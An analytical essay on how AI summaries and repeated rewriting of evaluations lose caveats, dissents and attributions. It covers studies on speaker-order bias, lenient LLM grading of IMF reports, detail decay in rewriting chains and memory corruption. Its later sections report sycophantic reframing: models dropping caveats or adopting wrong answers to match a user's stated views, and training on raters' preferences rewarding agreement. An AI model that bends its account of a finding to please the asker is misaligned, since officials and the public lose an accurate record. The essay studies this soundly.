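A summary can lose even more from a parliamentary debate than from an evaluation with one dissent, because a debate may have twenty or more speakers and most of what matters is who argued what. Ordinary measures of summary quality are poor at detecting when views are attributed to the wrong speaker. In a made-up debate about an office budget for doughnuts, a summary that swapped the views of a supporter and an opponent scored 0.72 on a standard measure of similarity, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62.

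*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) scores how well a summary represents each speaker. Five models summarized 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker, and software compared this with the original speech. Speakers left out entirely scored 0. Human annotators judged 96% of a sample of these extractions accurate. The measure still has some of the old weakness. In the doughnut debate, it gave the accurate paraphrase 0.56 and the swapped version only slightly less, 0.50.

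To estimate how speaking order affected the scores, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve for each model:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²))

Here x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the start to 1 for the end. For Claude Sonnet 4, β₀ is −0.174, β₁ is −4.410 and β₂ is 3.311. In the middle of the debate, where x is 0.5, the expression in brackets comes to −1.55 and the score to 0.17. The same calculation with the other published coefficients gives these scores:

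| Model | One pass: start | Middle | End | In stages: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When Sonnet 4 summarized a whole debate in one pass, it represented a speaker in the middle less than half as well as one at the start. The two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, gave more weight to speakers at the end and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 covered speakers almost evenly regardless of position, which suggests that this problem may shrink as models improve.

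Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the bias towards early or late speakers. With GPT-5, the instruction lowered scores throughout the debate, and scores for the middle fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

Working in stages helped more. The model first summarized every speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. It then wrote one summary of all the positions, another of all the arguments and so on, and combined these into the final text. With this method, every model represented the speakers more evenly, but Haiku 4.5 did so mostly by representing the early speakers worse.

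The second stage also matters more than the paper's conclusion suggests. When the models summarized each speech and went straight to the final text, GPT-5's scores became more even across the debate and the Claude models' scores hardly changed. Phi-4's scores became much more lopsided, as its score for the end of the debate rose from 0.19 to 0.55 while its score for the middle stayed at 0.08. A parliament that adopts this method should therefore test the whole sequence on its own model.

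Summaries also represented speakers of other languages less faithfully than speakers of English, although speaking order had a larger effect. The gap appeared even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that some meaning was lost in translation, since the Parliament often translates through an intermediate language. The measure may also explain part of the gap, because it compares an English summary with a speech in its original language, and the software for such comparisons is weaker in less common languages. An English summary of an Estonian speech might therefore score lower than an equally accurate summary of an English one.

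The summaries kept more of the speeches by left-of-centre parties than of those by other parties, most clearly when Claude models wrote them. Accuracy in reporting what was kept did not differ in the same way. In Phi-4's summaries, the gap became measurable only after the staged method stopped whole speeches from being left out. The analysis adjusted for speaking order but not for language or speech length, so some of the gap could have other causes. The study also didn't include human summaries, and a parliamentary clerk might have favoured some speakers too.

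### Kinder grades for old reports

A rating compresses a report further than a summary does, to a single number. Ganum and Atashbar (2026), in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, tested whether GPT models could rate past reports from the authors' own institution, the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF reviews most member countries' economies every year and publishes the staff's reports. Economists had already rated 543 of these reports, from 2016 to 2024, on how well they covered the links between a country's financial system and the rest of its economy. The models read the same reports and answered the same questions, giving ratings from 1 to 4 in steps of 0.1.

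The headline result is that the more advanced models were 71% to 75% accurate on the 2024 reports. "Accurate" here loosely means that the model and the economists both rated a report at 3 or above, or both rated it below 3. Their overall ratings matched exactly at most 5% of the time, though they were within half a point on 66% to 74% of the reports.

Accuracy of this kind depends heavily on how many reports are good. Judging by the paper's other figures, economists rated about 54% of the 2024 reports at 3 or above, so a model that called every report strong would have been 54% accurate. In 2022, only about 24% of the reports were rated that high. A model that called every report weak would then have been 76% accurate, while the best real model was 59% accurate. Part of the apparent improvement by 2024 therefore came from better-rated reports, which favor a model that rates generously.

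The models' mistakes were mostly failures to recognize weak reports. On the 2024 reports, GPT-5 recognized 97% of those economists considered strong but, by the same calculation, only about 41% of those they considered weak. GPT-o1 did best on the weak reports, recognizing about 58%. A ministry that asked such a model which of its old evaluations to distrust would get a list that left out many of the weak ones.

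The models' ratings were also less spread out than the economists'. On average, economists rated reports on low-income countries 0.77 points below those on advanced economies, while GPT-5's gap was 0.41. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with a gap of 0.85.

Ganum and Atashbar offer several explanations for the optimism. Models may have learned from text that is mostly neutral or positive, and developers train them to be helpful, which may discourage harsh verdicts. Models may also give a report credit for merely mentioning a topic, and there is some direct evidence for this. On a yes-or-no question about whether a report discussed financial policies outside a fixed list, models often answered yes because the report mentioned, for example, deposit insurance or crypto regulation, while economists answered no because they saw no substantive discussion.

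Two other explanations attribute part of the gap to the economists. They may have graded reports against each other, while the model read each one in isolation. But grading on a curve within each year would have kept the share of strong reports fairly steady, and that share more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. The economists may also have known things about a country that the report omitted. That would explain why they disagreed with the model, but it would explain the model's optimism only if most of what they knew counted against the reports.

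The paper doesn't measure how often two economists would have agreed with each other, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is ordinary. It does report that when GPT-4.1 rated a sample of 35 reports again, with the same prompt and settings, the new ratings matched the old ones 83% of the time by the same loose standard. About one rating in six moved between strong and weak. On yes-or-no questions, the answers matched 93% of the time, which is a reason to ask a model whether an evaluation reports a dissent rather than how balanced the evaluation is.

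### When the summary is calmer than the source

In the most favourable large study, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political news articles from 15 US outlets. The built-in tools in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet produced the summaries. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something a reader could not verify from the article.

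Most of the unsupported sentences were imprecise or added background that was usually true. Fewer than 1% of all sentences were made up. Summaries in a hand-checked sample averaged about ten sentences, so a typical one would have one or two that the article didn't fully support, and roughly one summary in four would contain a contradiction. That is good enough for deciding whether to read an article, but less adequate for a briefing in which one of the ten sentences contradicts the source.

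This is compatible with the evidence that summaries drop caveats and speakers, because Xia and colleagues measured faithfulness, not coverage. They also had no human summaries for comparison.

The summaries toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and reduced political slant in about 31% of the slanted ones. Articles without slant nearly always received neutral summaries. The tools handled stances on Republicans unevenly, neutralizing 41% of the favourable articles but only 23% of the critical ones. For Democrats the two rates were almost equal, at 35% and 33%.

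This can make a collection more lopsided even as each item becomes more neutral. Among the original articles, those critical of Republicans outnumbered favourable ones by about 5 to 1. Applying the two rates gives a ratio of about 6.6 to 1 among the summaries, ignoring the few neutral articles whose summaries were not neutral. Xia and colleagues suspect the cause is how writers express praise and criticism, not a political preference in the tools, but a reader of the summaries would see the same imbalance either way.

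Whether less slant improves the record depends on what the slant conveyed. If a columnist calls a minister a clown, a summary can omit the insult and lose little. But Xia and colleagues point out that framing and tone also convey how important or urgent a writer considers something to be. In a past analysis, that is often part of the finding. "We advise strongly against" is stronger than "we see risks in", and an official who reads "further study" in place of either has received different advice. The standard of faithfulness used so far includes the strength of a finding, so this substitution changes the record even if every fact is right.

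There is a case for toning down an angry dissent in a summary. Officials want to know what an evaluation found, and the anger may attract more attention than the dissent's evidence deserves. A calmer account might help a minister judge the comparison group on its merits. But the anger may itself be informative, for instance if the dissenter had raised the problem three times and the team had ignored it, and the minister can't weigh that if the summary has removed it.

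A summary can report a strongly worded dissent in neutral language. "One evaluator called the comparison group indefensible and refused to endorse the estimate" does this, and it is hardly longer than "one evaluator raised concerns about the comparison group". It also gives anyone who later shortens the briefing a definite statement to keep.

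## What repeated rewriting does to a finding

Officials usually summarize a finding more than once. They cut an evaluation down to an executive summary, the summary to a briefing and the briefing to a speaking note, and later somebody quotes the speaking note in a new report. Each writer tends to work from the previous text because it is shorter and they already have it. If staff save an AI assistant's answers and the software indexes them, the assistant can add another round of rewriting by basing a new answer on an earlier one instead of the evaluation.

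The job-training finding might go through five rewritings like this:

| Text | Wording | Points left, of five |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, 2014 | "Two years after training, participants at the urban sites earned 4% more than the comparison group. We have medium confidence in this estimate. One of us does not endorse it." | 5 |
| Executive summary | "Participants in cities earned 4% more after two years. Confidence in the estimate is medium." | 4 |
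| Briefing | "In cities, the programme raised earnings by 4% after two years." | 3 |
| Speaking note | "The programme raised earnings by 4%." | 1 |
| New report | "The ministry has established that training raises earnings by 4%." | 1 |
| Assistant's answer | "Yes. The ministry's latest report confirms that training raises earnings by 4%." | 1 |

The count stays at one over the last two steps, but the claim becomes broader and more certain. A claim about one programme becomes a claim about training in general, and a disputed estimate becomes something the ministry has established. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), a benchmark for AI memory systems, has a category for this error, in which a stored note omits the source or the uncertainty and presents a claim as fact.

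### A simple model of loss

If every rewriting keeps a share r of the details that reach it, the share left after n rewritings is

share left = rⁿ

With r = 0.95, about 60% of the details remain after ten rewritings, and half are gone after thirteen or fourteen. The ministry's chain went from five points to one in five rewritings, so its average r was about 0.72.

Some details survive rewriting better than others, but the model assumes they are all equally likely to be lost. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, marked 26 details in a 195-word news story about a city's libraries. They had Gemini 3 Flash pass on "the important parts" 100 times in a row, seeing only the previous version each time, and ran the whole chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 details (34%) survived, and nearly all the loss came in the first 20 steps. A retention rate r of about 0.95 per step fits those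 20 steps well, but at that rate less than one detail would have survived to step 100.

A better model divides the details into two groups. If nine never disappear and the other 17 halve in number at every step, 9 + 17 × 0.5ⁿ remain after n steps, which is 17.5 after one step and about 9.5 after five. A detail's chance of surviving then depends on its group. The city's name survived in every chain, while hedges had a half-life of one step, and percentages, quotations and durations had half-lives of one to three. These rates rest on one article with only a few details of each kind. But they suggest that "medium confidence", "two years" and even "4%" are likely to be lost early when the 2014 evaluation is repeatedly rewritten.

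Dissenting views may survive no better. When Ghafouri and Ferrara started from a text that attributed three views on data access to different people, fewer than one survived on average. Asking the model to write up the final version of the library story for a human reader recovered almost nothing that had been lost. People who read texts from the end of such chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

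### Errors that settle and errors that grow

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. They measured how closely each English version matched the original in wording and general meaning, and used FActScore to check its faithfulness claim by claim. When Llama 3.1 8B translated news stories, factual accuracy fell about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French.

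One story began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After 100 rounds of translation into Thai and back, the story was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, followed by an explosion. The number survived, much as "4%" does in the ministry's chain, but it now referred to compensation in dollars instead of the car's value in pounds.

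The loss of facts can also level off because few are left. In the hardest setup, two models shared the work of translating a text through four languages in each round. The factual score was 0.054 after ten rounds, or fifty translations, and 0.04 after a hundred rounds. When the models rephrased news stories in English, accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by round 100.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, helped preserve facts. Near zero, Llama's factual score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. A stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail, also preserved more than a simple request to translate. Mohamed and colleagues tested both changes on only 30 news stories, with a model far weaker than the ones officials use now.

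Low randomness can stop the drift because a model with no randomness always rewrites the same text in the same way, so once it reproduces an earlier version, the chain can only repeat itself. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of chains that settle into short cycles like this even with some randomness, and of others that keep drifting. The version a chain settles on may still be wrong.

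Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured whether rewriting made claims sound more certain, and found that setting the temperature to zero, which minimises randomness, made this distortion worse. A policy body that lowers the temperature to keep its facts accurate could therefore end up with firmer claims than its evaluators made.

Models also paraphrased single sentences five times in a row. In sentences from scientific papers, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. In radiology reports, the change accumulated. Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. That is less than the 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) expected if each paraphrase had independently inflated a fifth of the remaining sentences.

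Over longer chains of rewriting, certainty may drift towards the middle. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging in certainty from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale. After 100 steps, all ten averaged close to 4.4. A finding of "medium confidence" might keep roughly the right certainty through such a chain, but only because every finding ends up as medium, so a minister could no longer tell a well-supported evaluation from a shaky one.

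People inflate findings too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies in which around 30% of scientific findings were stated with more certainty as human writers passed them between media outlets. Those studies didn't have people rewrite the same sentence repeatedly, so it is unclear whether the certainty would level off or keep growing.

### One document, edited many times

A ministry may also keep a standing brief on employment policy and have an assistant update it every month. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested long series of edits by pairing each edit with its reverse. For example, a model might split a set of accounts into files by type of expense and then merge them again, which should restore the original exactly.

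After ten such round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 81% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73% and GPT-5.4 72%. Gemini had kept 96.8% after the first round trip. If it had continued to lose content at that rate, it would have kept 72% after ten, so its losses slowed. Losses still seem to continue beyond ten round trips. In a longer test, GPT-5.4 was down to 59% after fifty and still losing content.

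The damage was more uneven than the averages suggest. About 80% of it came from round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, and 62% of Gemini's runs had no such failure. An official who spot-checked a few updates would probably find nothing wrong. The strongest models also tended to corrupt content rather than delete it, which is harder to notice. Newer models probably do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models on this test rose from 15% to 72% in 16 months. Most updates to a brief are also less drastic than taking it apart and reassembling it.

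### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Some AI agents keep notes on how they solved past problems and revise them after each new one. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI puzzles, where the solver must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without notes. After repeatedly rewriting its notes on those puzzles, with the correct solutions provided, it solved about 54% of them. (The abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the body of the paper gives it as the share it solved.) When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%.

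The drop from 100% overstates the harm, because the researchers picked puzzles the model was known to solve. In ten repeated runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting.

Zhang and colleagues then varied what the model could do when it updated its notes:

| How the model updated its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
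| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw record and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting in place the most damaging step. But stopping it gained only 6.8 points when the model could still see its old notes, and hiding those notes gained another 20. The more useful rule for a ministry may therefore be to write each new summary without looking at the last one.

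Stronger models show the same rise and fall, but they don't always end up worse than they were without notes. With notes, GPT-5.5 peaked at 80% and ended at 68%, below its 78% without them. Claude Sonnet 5 peaked at 58% and ended at 48%, above its 40% without notes.

These tasks only partly resemble keeping institutional records. The scores measure how often an agent solves puzzles, so they can't be used to predict how often a ministry's assistant would misreport a finding. Ministries also don't normally overwrite their evaluations. The closest equivalent to the memory these agents rewrite is a "lessons learned" page that staff revise after every new study. Two of the faults that Zhang and colleagues identified would do real damage there. The models merged lessons from different kinds of problem and dropped the conditions under which a lesson held. A ministry's assistant might likewise merge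 findings on job training with findings on apprenticeships, or omit that a result held only in cities.

### Exact words or notes about them

*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of verbatim and rewritten memory, because it changed only what the system stored and kept the search and the answering model the same. When the system stored exact passages from long conversations, it answered 43.9% of one set of questions correctly and 67.4% of another. When it stored notes that a model had extracted from the same conversations, it answered 28.0% and 45.4%. In one example, from a discussion about programming, the instruction "Please use type hints everywhere" becomes "the user prefers type hints", which loses the word "everywhere", the same kind of detail as "only in cities".

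Storing the notes alongside the exact passages gave 42.5% and 64.6%, not significantly different from the passages alone. Notes therefore seem to do a lot of harm when they replace the original passages but little when stored with them. With exact passages, though, the system correctly declined to answer only 6.5% of the time on one set of questions that had no answer in the record, compared with 15.0% when it had only notes.

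Keeping the original wording helps only if the system keeps the right passages. In *EMBER*, Li, Banerjee and Che (2026) limited memory to 8,192 tokens of source text and made the system choose what to keep before it knew the question. EMBER, a model trained to select excerpts and attach search terms to them, scored 0.30 on a 0-to-1 scale for overlap with the correct answer. Summaries alone scored 0.12, but they had no such training. A simple rule for keeping snippets is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.18. Random excerpts scored 0.04. Scores were between 0.36 and 0.45 when the full record was available, and a ministry can usually keep the full record.

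### When the archive fills with the assistant's answers

Saved answers can also change what later searches find. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models answer questions from real web pages, then turned some of the answers into articles and added them to the sources for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This never happened in control runs without the model's own articles. A single such article could be enough to start it, because models cited their own text disproportionately, even after the researchers adjusted for quality.

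Luck partly determined which answer won. In nine runs of a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, different names survived each time. Convergence would be welcome for a question with one right answer, such as what gain the 2014 evaluation reported, but Druck and Smith left such questions out. The danger is greater for a question like "What have we learned about job training?" If the first few saved answers happen to omit the 2019 follow-up, the ministry's standard account could end up omitting it too.

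The authors work for a company, Graphite Growth, and used web questions, not an official archive. Two of their three designs also put the self-written articles straight into the prompt, without testing whether a search would retrieve them over other documents. Even so, this is the best evidence so far for the loop of filing and retrieving that Varone and colleagues described without data.

Saved answers may also crowd the originals out of search results. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) describe AI-written pages doing this to other sources in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. If a ministry's search returns eight passages and the archive holds ten saved answers about the 4% gain, those answers could take all eight places. An official would then see eight documents that agree, all derived from one page of one evaluation.

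### Summaries for finding, originals for evidence

Keeping only the originals isn't a complete solution. Forty evaluations of 40,000 words come to 1.6 million words, which is too much for a minister to read or for a million-token prompt to hold. In the comparison by An, using exact passages also cost 65% more per question, though the cost per correct answer was about the same. And some patterns appear only when somebody compares reports. For example, no single evaluation would show that nine training schemes all produced gains that faded within five years. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need such abstractions, because raw records grow without limit.

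A reasonable design uses summaries to find documents and originals as evidence. A model writes a short summary of each report directly from the original. The software indexes both the summaries and the original passages, because a search of the summaries alone could miss a dissent they omit. When a summary matches a question, the software gives the model the original text. The ministry keeps saved answers in its records but leaves them out of this index.

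Losses mostly stop compounding if each writer works from the original evaluation rather than from the latest summary of it. Five successive rewritings that each keep 95% of the details leave 77% of them, whereas five texts each written from the evaluation would all keep 95%.

Pages that combine many reports are harder to keep accurate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) proposes storing lessons as separate numbered items and changing only the relevant ones, which avoids rewriting the whole page. But Zhang and colleagues tested it alongside six other memory systems, and the performance of all seven fell from its peak in at least one setting. Starting again from the original reports also has a limit. In *MemForest* (2026), a single summary kept at least 95% of the facts only up to about 16 inputs. Forty evaluations would need several summaries and then a summary of those, so the findings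 would be rewritten twice.

A pattern across forty evaluations also has no single original report that can be cited as evidence for it. The ministry would do better to publish the pattern as a new analysis, with an author, a date and a list of the reports it draws on, than to leave it in an assistant's notes as if it were an established finding.

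## Sycophantic reframing: when the answer bends to the person asking

Unlike the losses described so far, sycophantic reframing depends on who is asking. It occurs when a model changes how it reports an old finding to match the asker's known or assumed wishes, without any new evidence. Suppose two officials ask the assistant about the 2014 evaluation of the job-training programme, and one mentions that the ministry's new minister favours the programme. If that official gets a rosier account from the same pages, the assistant has reframed the finding.

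This definition leaves out motive, whereas in ordinary English a sycophant flatters people to gain something from them. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that researchers have borrowed the word without checking whether people perceive the answers as flattery. They suggest "agreeableness bias" for studies that skip this check. The objection is fair, but a policy body mainly needs to know whether the account of the evaluation changed with the asker. It can run a paired-question test by asking the same question about the same document twice, changing only the asker's stated view or role, and comparing the answers.

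### Four answers to one minister

Suppose the minister asks, "What did the 2014 evaluation find? I believe it showed that training works." An assistant may legitimately adapt its language to the minister, take new evidence into account, or argue openly that the evaluators were wrong. On a quick reading, any of these can look like sycophantic reframing.

| Kind of answer | What the assistant writes |
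|---|---|
| Tailored language | "Two years after the training, people who took it earned 4% more than similar people who didn't, but only in cities. The evaluators were moderately sure of this, and one of them disagreed." |
| Update on new evidence | "In 2014 the evaluators found a 4% gain in cities after two years, with medium confidence and one dissent. The 2019 follow-up that your office has just added found that the gain had faded." |
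| Open argument | "The evaluators put the gain at 4%, in cities only, with medium confidence. That estimate may be wrong, because the comparison group looks unsuitable, as one of them argued at the time." |
| Sycophantic reframing | "Yes. The 2014 evaluation showed that training works. Participants earned 4% more after two years." |

The tailored answer replaces "comparison group" with everyday words and keeps all five points. The update names the document that prompted the change. The open argument separates the evaluators' finding from the case against it, so the minister can accept one and reject the other. The last answer omits the cities, the confidence level and the dissent, apparently only because of what the minister believes.

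Reframing can also favour the programme's opponents. A minister who wanted to close the programme might read, "The evaluators found a gain of only 4%, limited to cities, and one of them rejected the estimate." Every part of that is accurate, so a judge who checked it claim by claim would pass it. The problem shows only when somebody compares it with the answer the programme's supporter received.

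Some cases are harder to classify, such as an answer that contains every caveat but opens with "The evaluation showed that training works" and mentions the cities only in a parenthesis at the end. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy over several turns of conversation, counts this as a fault if a reader who stopped after the opening sentences would come away with the conclusion the user favoured. That seems right for ministers, who often stop there. But if the assistant puts the cities last no matter who asks, the summary is poor but not sycophantic.

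A minister may also ask for only one side, such as "the evidence for the programme that I can use in parliament". An assistant can reasonably supply this, as a civil servant would, if it labels the answer as the case for the programme. The answer becomes misleading when somebody files it as a summary of the evaluation.

The hardest case is when a minister asserts a fact, such as "You have the draft. The final version covers rural areas too." The minister could be right, so the assistant should look for another version and report the one it has until it finds another. Accepting the claim without checking would be sycophantic, but ignoring it would also be a mistake, and the rules in *FIGS* count it as a failure when a model doesn't update after getting good new reasons.

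### How training can reward agreement

Developers commonly show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If the raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the language model learns to agree. A rater comparing two accounts of an evaluation usually hasn't read the evaluation, so they won't mark an answer down for omitting a dissent, but they might mark it down for contradicting the user. Ganum and Atashbar suspected that this kind of training led models to rate old IMF reports generously.

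The raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of raters' choices between two answers. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid workers, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from users of the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

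The gap was also often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But where users made invalid moral claims, it reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and was slightly negative in Community Alignment, so the result depends a good deal on whom a developer asks. These figures weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them, but don't refute it, since a model could learn from many correct agreements that agreement is rewarded in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed the choices but did not train a model on them.

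The researchers did train a model to test another possible cause. Developers often replace the human rater with a language model that grades answers against a written rubric. The researchers had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, with no mention of sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training on 20 such rubrics, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% after training on rubrics for the opposite values. This difference is small, and the researchers had picked those 20 values because they expected an effect. For values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

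The largest effect came from giving already trained models a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the user's apparent views rather than to the presence of a profile. Stored conversations can have a similar effect, though *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found a smaller one when the memory kept the assistant's position as well as the user's.

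With no user profile supplied, users who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement got inappropriate agreement 34% of the time, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to disagreement. The two groups asked different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Still, there is no harm in a minister adding "tell me if I have this wrong" to a question.

### The case that it is ordinary updating

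In October 2026, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argued in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that this account overemphasizes the user. Models revise their answers in response to almost anything their prompt asserts, which is usually what people want. On this view, sycophancy is the same process, but with too much weight given to the user's belief, which is weak evidence.

To test this, they took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. They used four recent models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when a credible source endorsed it than when the user did. They also adopted it more often when the source's stated track record was better. When the user and a credible source backed different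 wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's.

The researchers then told the models that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's claim had about as much influence as before. Shapira and colleagues take this as evidence that the models weren't trying to please an audience.

I think this last step is the weakest, because a habit a model learned from people's approval would probably persist when nobody is watching.

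The models also followed unsupported claims more often when they came from the user than from a neutral third party, as one would expect if training on approval had given users' claims extra weight. The two explanations are therefore compatible.

A model that resists its users' suggestions may also resist suggestions from other sources, including credible ones. In a further test, half the added claims were correct and would have fixed a wrong answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts that warned models against deferring to the user also made them less responsive to other sources.

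The researchers found the same link inside two small open models. They identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users and kept nearly all their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. When they repeated the original selection with fresh examples, 70% to 85% were the same, so deferring to users and accepting reliable corrections seem to depend on only some of the same weights.

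A ministry that tells its assistant to distrust the person asking might therefore get one that is slow to accept the 2019 follow-up. This trade-off is probably milder for reporting old findings than for general knowledge. In these tests, the user's claim competed with the model's memory. The 2014 evaluators' findings are written in their report, so the minister's belief about them adds almost no information.

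### Disputing a climate assessment

In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model the source text is enough to keep its answers from bending to the user. They used the fourth and fifth US National Climate Assessments, which experts from several agencies write under a mandate from Congress. Each main finding in the assessments comes with a description of the evidence, a list of research gaps, and a confidence level (very high, high, medium or low) with the reasons for it.

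The researchers drew 770 claims from the assessments and asked 19 open models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, to choose the confidence level given in the assessment. Each model saw the claim alone, then with the evidence, then with the research gaps added, and finally with the confidence statement as well. At each of these four stages, the user stayed neutral, stated a contrary belief, asked whether the model was overestimating, or reported that several researchers disagreed, which made 16 conditions. When applying pressure, the user always pushed for the confidence level farthest from the correct one, such as "low" for a high-confidence claim.

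When Mistral-7B was given only the claim and the user was neutral, it was right 52.9% of the time. When the user appealed to other researchers, its accuracy fell to 4.3%. The table shows how accurate the models were under that appeal as they received more of the assessment.

| Model | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps | With confidence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
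| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

Mistral's score fell sharply, from 52.9% to 4.3%, but this is little evidence about the role of documents, because the model had none to rely on. Its starting score was also slightly below the 53.9% that a model would get by always answering "high", since the authors had assigned high confidence to that share of the claims. The smallest Gemma model scored 54.2% both with and without the appeal, but this may be because it gave nearly the same answer every time, not because it was robust.

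The last column is more worrying for an archive. The confidence statement normally names the level, so the models had been given the answer, yet Mistral still got about four claims in ten wrong. Some of those errors would probably have occurred with a neutral user too. Mistral had recovered most of its lost accuracy earlier, when it received the evidence, but it exceeded its starting accuracy only with the confidence statement.

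Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B became more sycophantic when given the evidence, and more so when given the research gaps. Koneru and colleagues suggest that statements of uncertainty, given without the original authors' overall judgement, leave more room to reinterpret the finding in the user's favour. This is plausible because the original authors had assigned high or very high confidence to 76% of the claims, and for all of these the user argued for "low", so a list of research gaps gave the model material that supported the user. If this explanation is right, the same list should help a model resist a user who argues for "very high". Separating the results by whether the user argued for lower or higher confidence would test that.

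A minister who disliked the programme might remark that the evidence is said to be thin. A model that had found the chapter on limitations, but not the sentence with "medium confidence", would have little basis for disagreeing. It makes more sense to attach the evaluators' overall judgement to the limitations than to leave the limitations out, since other users need them.

The researchers also measured how far off the models were, with a score for ordered categories:

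RPS = Σₖ (Pₖ − Oₖ)²

k runs over the first three of the four levels. Pₖ is the total probability that the model gives to levels 1 to k, and Oₖ is 1 if the right level is among them and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the right level is "high", the second of the four. A model that is certain of "medium" scores 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, and one that is certain of "low" scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the larger error counts double. Under the most damaging kinds of pressure, models missed the right level more often and moved further from it. The greater distance is partly due to the test's design, because the user always argued for the level farthest from the right one.

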